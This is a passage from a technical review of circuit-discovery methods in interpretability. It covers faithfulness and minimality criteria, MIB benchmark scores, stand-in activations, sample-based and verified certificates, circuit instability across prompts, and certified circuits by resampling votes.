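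For the XOR network, we can make the test monotone by letting each of the first five nodes take either value independently when it is outside the circuit. A circuit that omits any of these nodes then fails, because changing that node's value reverses the output. Greedy pruning still returns five nodes, which is now the minimum only because the stricter test rejects circuits that rely on the effects of other nodes cancelling out.

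### A lower bound on circuit size

A subset-minimal circuit can still be much larger than the smallest valid circuit. For monotone tests, Hadad and colleagues bound the minimum size from below using blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal makes the full network fail. Every valid circuit contains at least one member of each blocking set. If a circuit contained none, removing the blocking set would leave the whole circuit in place, so by monotonicity the network would still pass.

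Suppose a task requires component A and either B₁ or B₂. Then {A} and {B₁, B₂} are blocking sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every blocking set, and a smallest hitting set is always a minimum-size circuit. Here, {A, B₁} and {A, B₂} are the smallest hitting sets.

Listing all blocking sets would take too long, so the program starts with the small ones. A smallest hitting set for an incomplete list can be too small to work as a circuit, but it is never larger than the smallest circuit, so its size is a lower bound. If the program has found only {A}, for example, the bound is 1. Component A fails the test by itself, so the program moves on to pairs, finds {B₁, B₂}, and raises the bound to 2. When a smallest hitting set passes the test, it is a minimum-size circuit. Finding a smallest hitting set is also NP-hard, but modern solvers can often find one.

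Hadad and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers with blocking sets of up to three components. Some circuits from greedy pruning were exactly as large as the bound, which proves that no smaller circuit would have passed. The method was the slowest of those they compared, because at each size up to the limit it has to test every set of components that does not already contain a known blocking set.

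The bound depends on monotonicity. Under the original test for the XOR network, removing any one of the first five nodes makes the full network fail, so each is a blocking set by itself. The method would therefore give a lower bound of five nodes for any valid circuit, although node 1 alone passes the test.

### Circuits that pass the usual tests

Kevin Wang and colleagues judged their GPT-2 circuit by three criteria. Let $F(C)$ be the performance of a circuit $C$ on the task and $M$ the full model:

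- $C$ is faithful if $|F(C)-F(M)|$ is small.
- $C$ is complete if $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of $C$, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to the same deletions.
- $C$ is minimal if, for every component $v$ in $C$, there is a set $K$ of other components in $C$ such that deleting $v$ after $K$ changes performance considerably.

Niels and Iván show in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that these criteria do not rule out superfluous parts. In their example, component A performs the task, two other components always output −1 and +1, and the network adds up all three. Deleting only one of the constants ruins the result, but deleting both changes nothing. Both {A, −1, +1} and {A} are faithful, complete and minimal by these definitions. The circuit {A, +1} is incomplete, but removing +1 makes it complete.

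Whether a circuit counts as minimal can also depend on how researchers divide up the network. If they treat the two constants as a single component, its output is 0 and deleting it makes no difference, so the full circuit is no longer minimal. The example also relies on setting deleted activations to zero. If researchers instead replaced them with activations from another text, the constants would stay the same and the output would not change. But two components that vary with the text and cancel each other would still cause the same problem.

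Completeness also conflicts with small size. In the example with A, B₁ and B₂, the circuit {A, B₁} is faithful and minimal. Deleting B₁ halves the circuit's performance but leaves the full model's unchanged, because B₂ takes over. A complete circuit must therefore include every backup. Niels and Iván think one can argue for or against this requirement. The answer depends on whether a user wants to know what the model normally uses or what someone would have to remove to disable the behaviour.

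### Rankings on MIB

MIB's circuit-localization track compares search methods on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are the one with John and Mary, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The benchmark measures faithfulness as

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the altered text, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does.

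Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the network, so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of size. CPR is the area under the resulting curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better). Methods do well on CPR by finding components that help the model answer correctly, and on CMD by matching the model's behaviour, which also means finding any components that work against the right answer.

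In the original comparison, EAP-IG did best on average. At a shared task in 2025, one team averaged the scores of four methods. Another team removed edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, and chose among the rest with integer programming. The table combines results from Mueller and colleagues and Arad and colleagues, with CPR before the slash and CMD after it:

| Method | GPT-2, John and Mary | Qwen-2.5, John and Mary | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
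|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Sign filter and integer programming | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |

Exact patching does well on GPT-2 but not on Qwen. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner among the methods, because the best one depends on the metric. The CPR and CMD in a table cell often cannot describe the same circuits, since CMD would then be at least the distance between CPR and 1. For example, a method with a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 must have selected different edges for each metric.

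*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported first place on the official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. At each training step, the method picks a random circuit size, patches the components that currently rank too low to fit, and adjusts the ranking to raise the logit difference. It therefore trains on sets of components instead of single ones.

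A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits prefer the right answer much more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues themselves identify two flaws in the metric. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for low values at others. The metric also weights circuit sizes linearly, so circuits that contain 50% to 100% of the network make up half of the range, and even a random ranking gains about 0.25 from that half. The circuits people might be able to read, which contain up to 1% of the network, make up 1% of the range.

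Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with the circuits that Arora and colleagues released, using whole heads and layers instead of edges. They found that the released circuits' higher CPR came mostly from overshooting the model. The average CMD was about 0.92 for those circuits and 0.24 for JuntaLearner's. Random circuits of edges get about 0.7, so by this measure the released circuits match the model less well than a random selection might.

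Neither metric measures the effect of removing the circuit from an otherwise intact model, so a circuit can score well while leaving out every backup. The metrics also don't test whether the circuit is specific to its task. On Qwen3-1.7B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the heads chosen by EAP-IG disabled most tasks about as well as the best methods. But for three of the five tasks, patching these heads damaged the other tasks more than the intended one, because many of the same heads ranked highly for every task.

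MIB can check edges against a known answer only in the model that Mueller and colleagues built for that purpose. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for real language models.

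## Scoring a circuit on a sample of inputs

When the correct circuit isn't known, researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness on a sample of prompts. They run the full model and the circuit on each prompt, compare the outputs, and average the results. Like any sampling estimate, the score depends on the prompts chosen. It also depends on what replaces the rest of the network and how the researchers combine the results across prompts.

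### Stand-in activations

Researchers usually replace a signal from outside the circuit with zero, its mean over a set of prompts, or its value on another prompt (the donor). Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this last method "resampling".

The choice of replacement value affects the circuit's decisions even in the bank network from the first section. Suppose that half of all applicants have a steady job and half have little debt, independently. Neuron J then outputs 1 for a quarter of them and 0 for the rest. The circuit made of neuron H and the output unit leaves J out. The full network approves an applicant with no home because she has a steady job and little debt. The circuit refuses her if J's output is replaced with zero or with its mean, 0.25, which J never outputs. If it is replaced with J's output for a random donor, the circuit approves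 her a quarter of the time.

Resampling at least uses values that occur in real runs, but they come from a different prompt and can be inconsistent with the rest of the computation. The score also depends on which prompt supplies the values (the donor), so Geng and colleagues run each prompt with three donors and average the results.

Researchers must also decide which connections count as part of the circuit. Suppose a search selects the edge from head A to head B. An edge-level test keeps only that edge, while a source-level test keeps every connection that leaves A, including many that the search rejected. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that source-level tests raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A reader who sees only the number of selected edges and a source-level score would attribute the accuracy of a much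 larger circuit to a small one.

### Averaging before or after the ratio

Many papers express faithfulness as a ratio, as MIB does: the circuit's change in output score between the altered and the original text, divided by the full model's. With $Q_n$ for the full model and $Q'_n$ for the circuit on prompt $n$, there are two ways to average over $N$ prompts:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n}\frac{Q'_n}{Q_n}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\sum_n Q'_n}{\sum_n Q_n}.$$

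The two can differ greatly. In this example, the circuit is off by 0.4 on every prompt:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Total | 8.1 | 7.7 | 0.95 |

The average of the three ratios is 2.27, which looks very poor, but the ratio of the totals is 0.95, which looks excellent. They differ because the full model hardly responds to the third prompt, so a small error there produces a very large ratio.

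Wu and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small on subject–verb agreement. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of the ratio from 1. For one template, most prompts had low values but one reached about 20, even though every prompt had its own circuit. Extreme values generally occurred where the full model's response was small, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. They therefore recommend the ratio of totals, which gives such prompts little weight.

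But the ratio of totals lets opposite errors cancel. If the full model's change is 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 6 on one and 2 on the other, both totals are 8 and the circuit gets a perfect score of 1. The average of the ratios, 1.5 and 0.5, is also 1. The errors show up only if we remove their signs before adding them. Dividing that sum by the full model's total change gives 4/8, or 0.5, for this circuit, and 1.2/8.1, or 0.15, for the one in the table. This measure also avoids exaggerating the third prompt above.

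A circuit can score well on one prompt by coincidence, and scores on single prompts are less steady than averages over many. On the prompt with the extreme value, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but adding more edges raised the unfaithfulness to about 80. Wu and colleagues therefore also report a pessimistic score for single prompts, which is the worst value at the given circuit size or any larger one.

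### What a sample can certify

A sample gives a clear guarantee if we count failures instead of averaging scores. A circuit fails on a prompt if its output differs from the model's by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent prompts is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops to 5% at $p\approx 0.003$. So if a circuit passes on all 1,000, its failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The limit is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ prompts, or 3% for 100. For three prompts, the exact limit is 63%, which is too weak to be useful.

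The guarantee holds only for the distribution that supplied the prompts. Suppose a researcher writes ten sentence templates and fills each with 100 random sets of names. If the circuit passes all 1,000 prompts, that is good evidence about how it handles new names in those ten templates, but very little evidence about how it handles an eleventh template. As with feature sets, the researcher must also choose the circuit before drawing the test prompts.

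Average scores are harder to certify because Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded score, and neither KL divergence nor the faithfulness ratio has an upper limit. A sample can easily miss a rare prompt whose error is large enough to change the true average. The inequality does apply to the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the model's answer, because that share is bounded.

In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned such checks into formal hypothesis tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues' work as part of the evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

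### Checking every input in a neighbourhood

Testing a circuit on a finite sample can't rule out failures on the inputs between the sampled points. Hadad and colleagues ruled them out for small vision networks with a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's output on every input in a region. They join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than the tolerance for every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel.

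They ran greedy pruning in two versions. The sampling version removed a component if the circuit stayed within the tolerance on three images of the same class. The verified version required this for every image in the neighbourhoods of the three. Both used zero as the stand-in. Hadad and colleagues then applied the verifier to the circuits from the sampling version:

| Dataset | Components in the network | Circuit size, sampled / verified | Sampled circuits that hold on the whole neighbourhood | Time per circuit, sampled / verified |
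|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s / 50 min |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s / 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s / 17 min |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 3 min |

All the verified circuits pass, as expected, because the search uses the same check. On average, they needed at most about three more components than the sampled circuits. Avoiding the sampled circuits' failures therefore added little to circuit size, though it took considerable computation.

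A circuit fails if it is wrong on even one image in the neighbourhood, and such images may be very rare, so the low percentages don't mean that sampled circuits are wrong on most images. The sampling version is also a weak baseline, because it checks only three images. A larger sample might have produced better circuits, although random images would probably still miss the worst case.

The results depend on the size of the neighbourhood. On MNIST, 46% of the sampled circuits passed when each pixel could change by 0.005, and none did at 0.05. At that larger size, the verified circuits averaged 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, so the guarantee required almost the whole network.

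They also depend on what has to stay the same. The main test limits the change in the score for the right class. Hadad and colleagues also tried a test that only required the right class to keep half its original lead over the runner-up. On MNIST, 73% of the sampled circuits passed it. These circuits averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the verified ones, so here the guarantee more than doubled the size. For a user who cares only about the predicted class, the sampled circuits are much more reliable than the main result suggests.

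A second experiment kept the input fixed and varied the stand-ins. The components outside the circuit could take any activations that an image in the neighbourhood produces. Depending on the dataset, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros as stand-ins stayed within the tolerance, as did 33% to 63% of those found with mean activations. These percentages exclude the 31% of CIFAR-10 circuits on which the verifier ran out of time. The verified search took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit. On MNIST its circuits were smaller, with 17 neurons against 19 or 20, probably because activations from nearly identical images disturb the network less than zeros do. On CIFAR-10 its circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they explain little.

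Verifying networks of this kind is NP-hard in general. The MNIST network has only 10,479 parameters, and GPT-2 Small has more than 10,000 times as many. Sampling is still the only practical choice for language models, so it matters how much the result changes with the sample.

### A different sample, a different circuit

Méloux and colleagues (2025) treated circuit discovery as statistical estimation. They found that EAP-IG's circuits change markedly with a new sample from the same distribution, and also change when the prompts are rephrased. Wu and colleagues followed up on both findings.

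They measured the similarity of two circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or about 0.67. To measure the effect of resampling, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the four resulting circuits. Conductance did at least as well as integrated gradients in this test, so part of the instability comes from the scoring method.

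Rephrasing the prompts has a larger effect, and better scoring doesn't remove it. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. On the task of completing a year with a later one, the circuits instead changed gradually from one template to the next.

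A circuit found on one prompt can fail on another, as one pair of prompts shows. The first was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent", where the next verb belongs to the parent. Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared 164. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones. The second prompt's own circuit gave them 7 points more, but the first prompt's circuit favoured the wrong forms by 22 points. The second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt, where it favoured the right forms by 26 points, compared with the full model's 35.

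Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also tested whether sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero and whose circuits are smaller, use one circuit for all templates. They used small models of Python code, and the task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The average overlap between templates was 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a sparse one of similar quality, so sparsity did not merge the circuits. Both figures are far above the 0.03 that random circuits of the same size would have, so templates in these models share a good part of their circuits, unlike the two groups in GPT-2.

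But a small overlap does not prove that the model computes the answer differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the tokens were in a task where the model has to copy a sequence, continuing "A B C D … A B C" with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control set that mixed the four bands. They ran the search method ACDC three times for each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

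Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits for different bands, with larger ones for rare tokens, but they conclude that the search returns one of many interchangeable circuits rather than one specialised for the band, and that small differences in the data affect which one it returns. When they tested the circuits on the other bands, the edges specific to one band helped on all of them. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most bands shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also returned different edges that did the same job.

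Their tests can detect a real difference. In small models they trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the models used different components for the two rules, and the same procedure found circuits that differed in both structure and function. On the copying task, it could still have missed an accuracy advantage below about 1 to 3 percentage points.

The two papers are compatible, because changing token frequency leaves the prompt's structure the same, while a new template can require the model to find the subject in a different place. The failed transfer between the senators and the teachers suggests that some templates use different computations, but this is a single pair that Wu and colleagues chose as an illustration. Testing every template's circuit on every other template would show how common such failures are. Until someone does this, nearly disjoint circuits are weak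 evidence of separate mechanisms.

### Voting on which components to keep

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that most runs select. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this kind of vote into a guarantee. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability $p$, and run the search on what remains.
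2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is in the circuit.
3. Certify a component as "in" if its inclusion probability is above a threshold $\tau$, with a margin for sampling error, and as "out" if its exclusion probability is. Otherwise, abstain.

The final circuit contains only the components that are certified as "in".

The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. Suppose two datasets differ by $r$ edits. With probability at least $p^r$, the random deletion removes every edited example, and what remains is then equally likely to come from either dataset. The edits can therefore lower a component's inclusion probability by at most $1-p^r$. If it was above $\tau$ before, it is still above one half as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12$. The largest whole number of edits that satisfies this is

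$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor.$$

For images, Anani and colleagues use $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, which gives $r=1$. One edit can lower the inclusion probability by up to 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55. A second edit could bring it below 0.5.

This argument shows that the majority vote stays the same on the edited dataset, but a component can still lose its certificate. The theorem in *Certified Circuits* is worded more strongly and implies that a certified component would keep its certificate. Suppose a search includes a component unless one particular image is present. On a dataset without that image, the component gets every vote. If someone adds the image, the component gets votes only in the 60% of runs that delete the image, so the method abstains and leaves the component out of the circuit.

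For language tasks, the guarantee covers between 8 and 59 edits to the dataset. The larger values come from deleting each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99. Each run then uses only one prompt on average, so editing the dataset has little effect.

Anani and colleagues' circuits were smaller than those of the underlying search methods. In GPT-2 Small, they matched EAP-IG's accuracy on new prompts of the same kind with 38% to 75% fewer edges. For ImageNet photographs, they reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the components, while the ordinary circuits peaked at 83% accuracy with 70% of the components. Running the search 1,000 times took only 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single run, because the program can reuse each image's scores.

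The accuracy on photographs is hard to interpret, though. Anani and colleagues test the circuit for a class only on images of that class, so a circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100% on crocodiles. On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate and the full model was 7% accurate, so the circuits do not reproduce the model's behaviour on these images.

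The certificate guarantees stability, not correctness. A search that ignored the data and always returned the same ten neurons would be certified against any number of edits to the dataset. If every crocodile photograph in the dataset shows water, the neurons that detect water may get nearly every vote, and replacing one photograph will not change that. Anani and colleagues find that the components without a certificate often respond to irrelevant features, such as the wrist in pictures of watches. But the vote can remove such a component only if the search selects it on some subsets of the data and not on others.

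### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness can be used to pick the better of two circuits of equal size. They scored both circuits on 100 prompts by KL divergence from the full model, using zero, mean or resampled stand-ins. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer, using only resampled stand-ins. When the task was to complete a year, any later year counted as right. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better KL score does worse on the second test.

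The tasks included four in pretrained language models, for which earlier researchers had published circuits, and ten in small models with known mechanisms. The published circuit for John and Mary gave the model's answer on 99% of the test prompts, but the one for documenting Python functions did so on only 34%.

Geng and colleagues first made alternatives without a search method, by swapping some parts of each circuit for parts outside it. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4% to 8% of the pairs of alternatives on the four language-model tasks. With zeros, it misranked 53% of the pairs on the year task, and the circuit it ranked higher was worse by 26 percentage points on average. But zeros did better than means in comparisons with the published circuit for John and Mary, where faithfulness misranked 4% of pairs with zeros and 34% with means.

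They then compared circuits from four search methods, one of which, Edge-SP, learns which edges to keep. The table shows the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks, with the average loss in percentage points in brackets:

| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
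| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Changing the output score does not help much. With resampling and all four methods together, the rate was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for the difference in probability.

With resampling, the loss is usually small. One percentage point on a test of 100 prompts is a single prompt, so some of these pairs may be in the wrong order only by chance. The two tests also measure different things, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of 0.0008 but gives the wrong name. A circuit that gives them 0.80 and 0.20 gives the right name but has a divergence of 0.21. The first circuit scores better on faithfulness, and someone who cares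 about probabilities might also prefer it. The large losses with zeros are harder to explain in these ways, and they are a good reason not to choose between circuits by a score that uses zeros alone.

Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the stand-ins, which alter the inputs to a circuit's components and affect some circuits more than others. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored the full model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections and checked any success on new prompts. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score. For 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of connections they could choose from, typically the inputs to a single component.

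With so many attempts per pair, the experiment shows that the stand-ins can decide a ranking, but not how often they are the main cause of a wrong one. It also shows that using activations from real prompts does not guarantee a correct ranking, because restoring signals also reversed the order in 49 of the 50 pairs that had been misranked with resampling. A circuit's score therefore depends on both the circuit and its stand-ins, and a comparison between two circuits is more convincing if it gives the same result with several kinds of stand-in.
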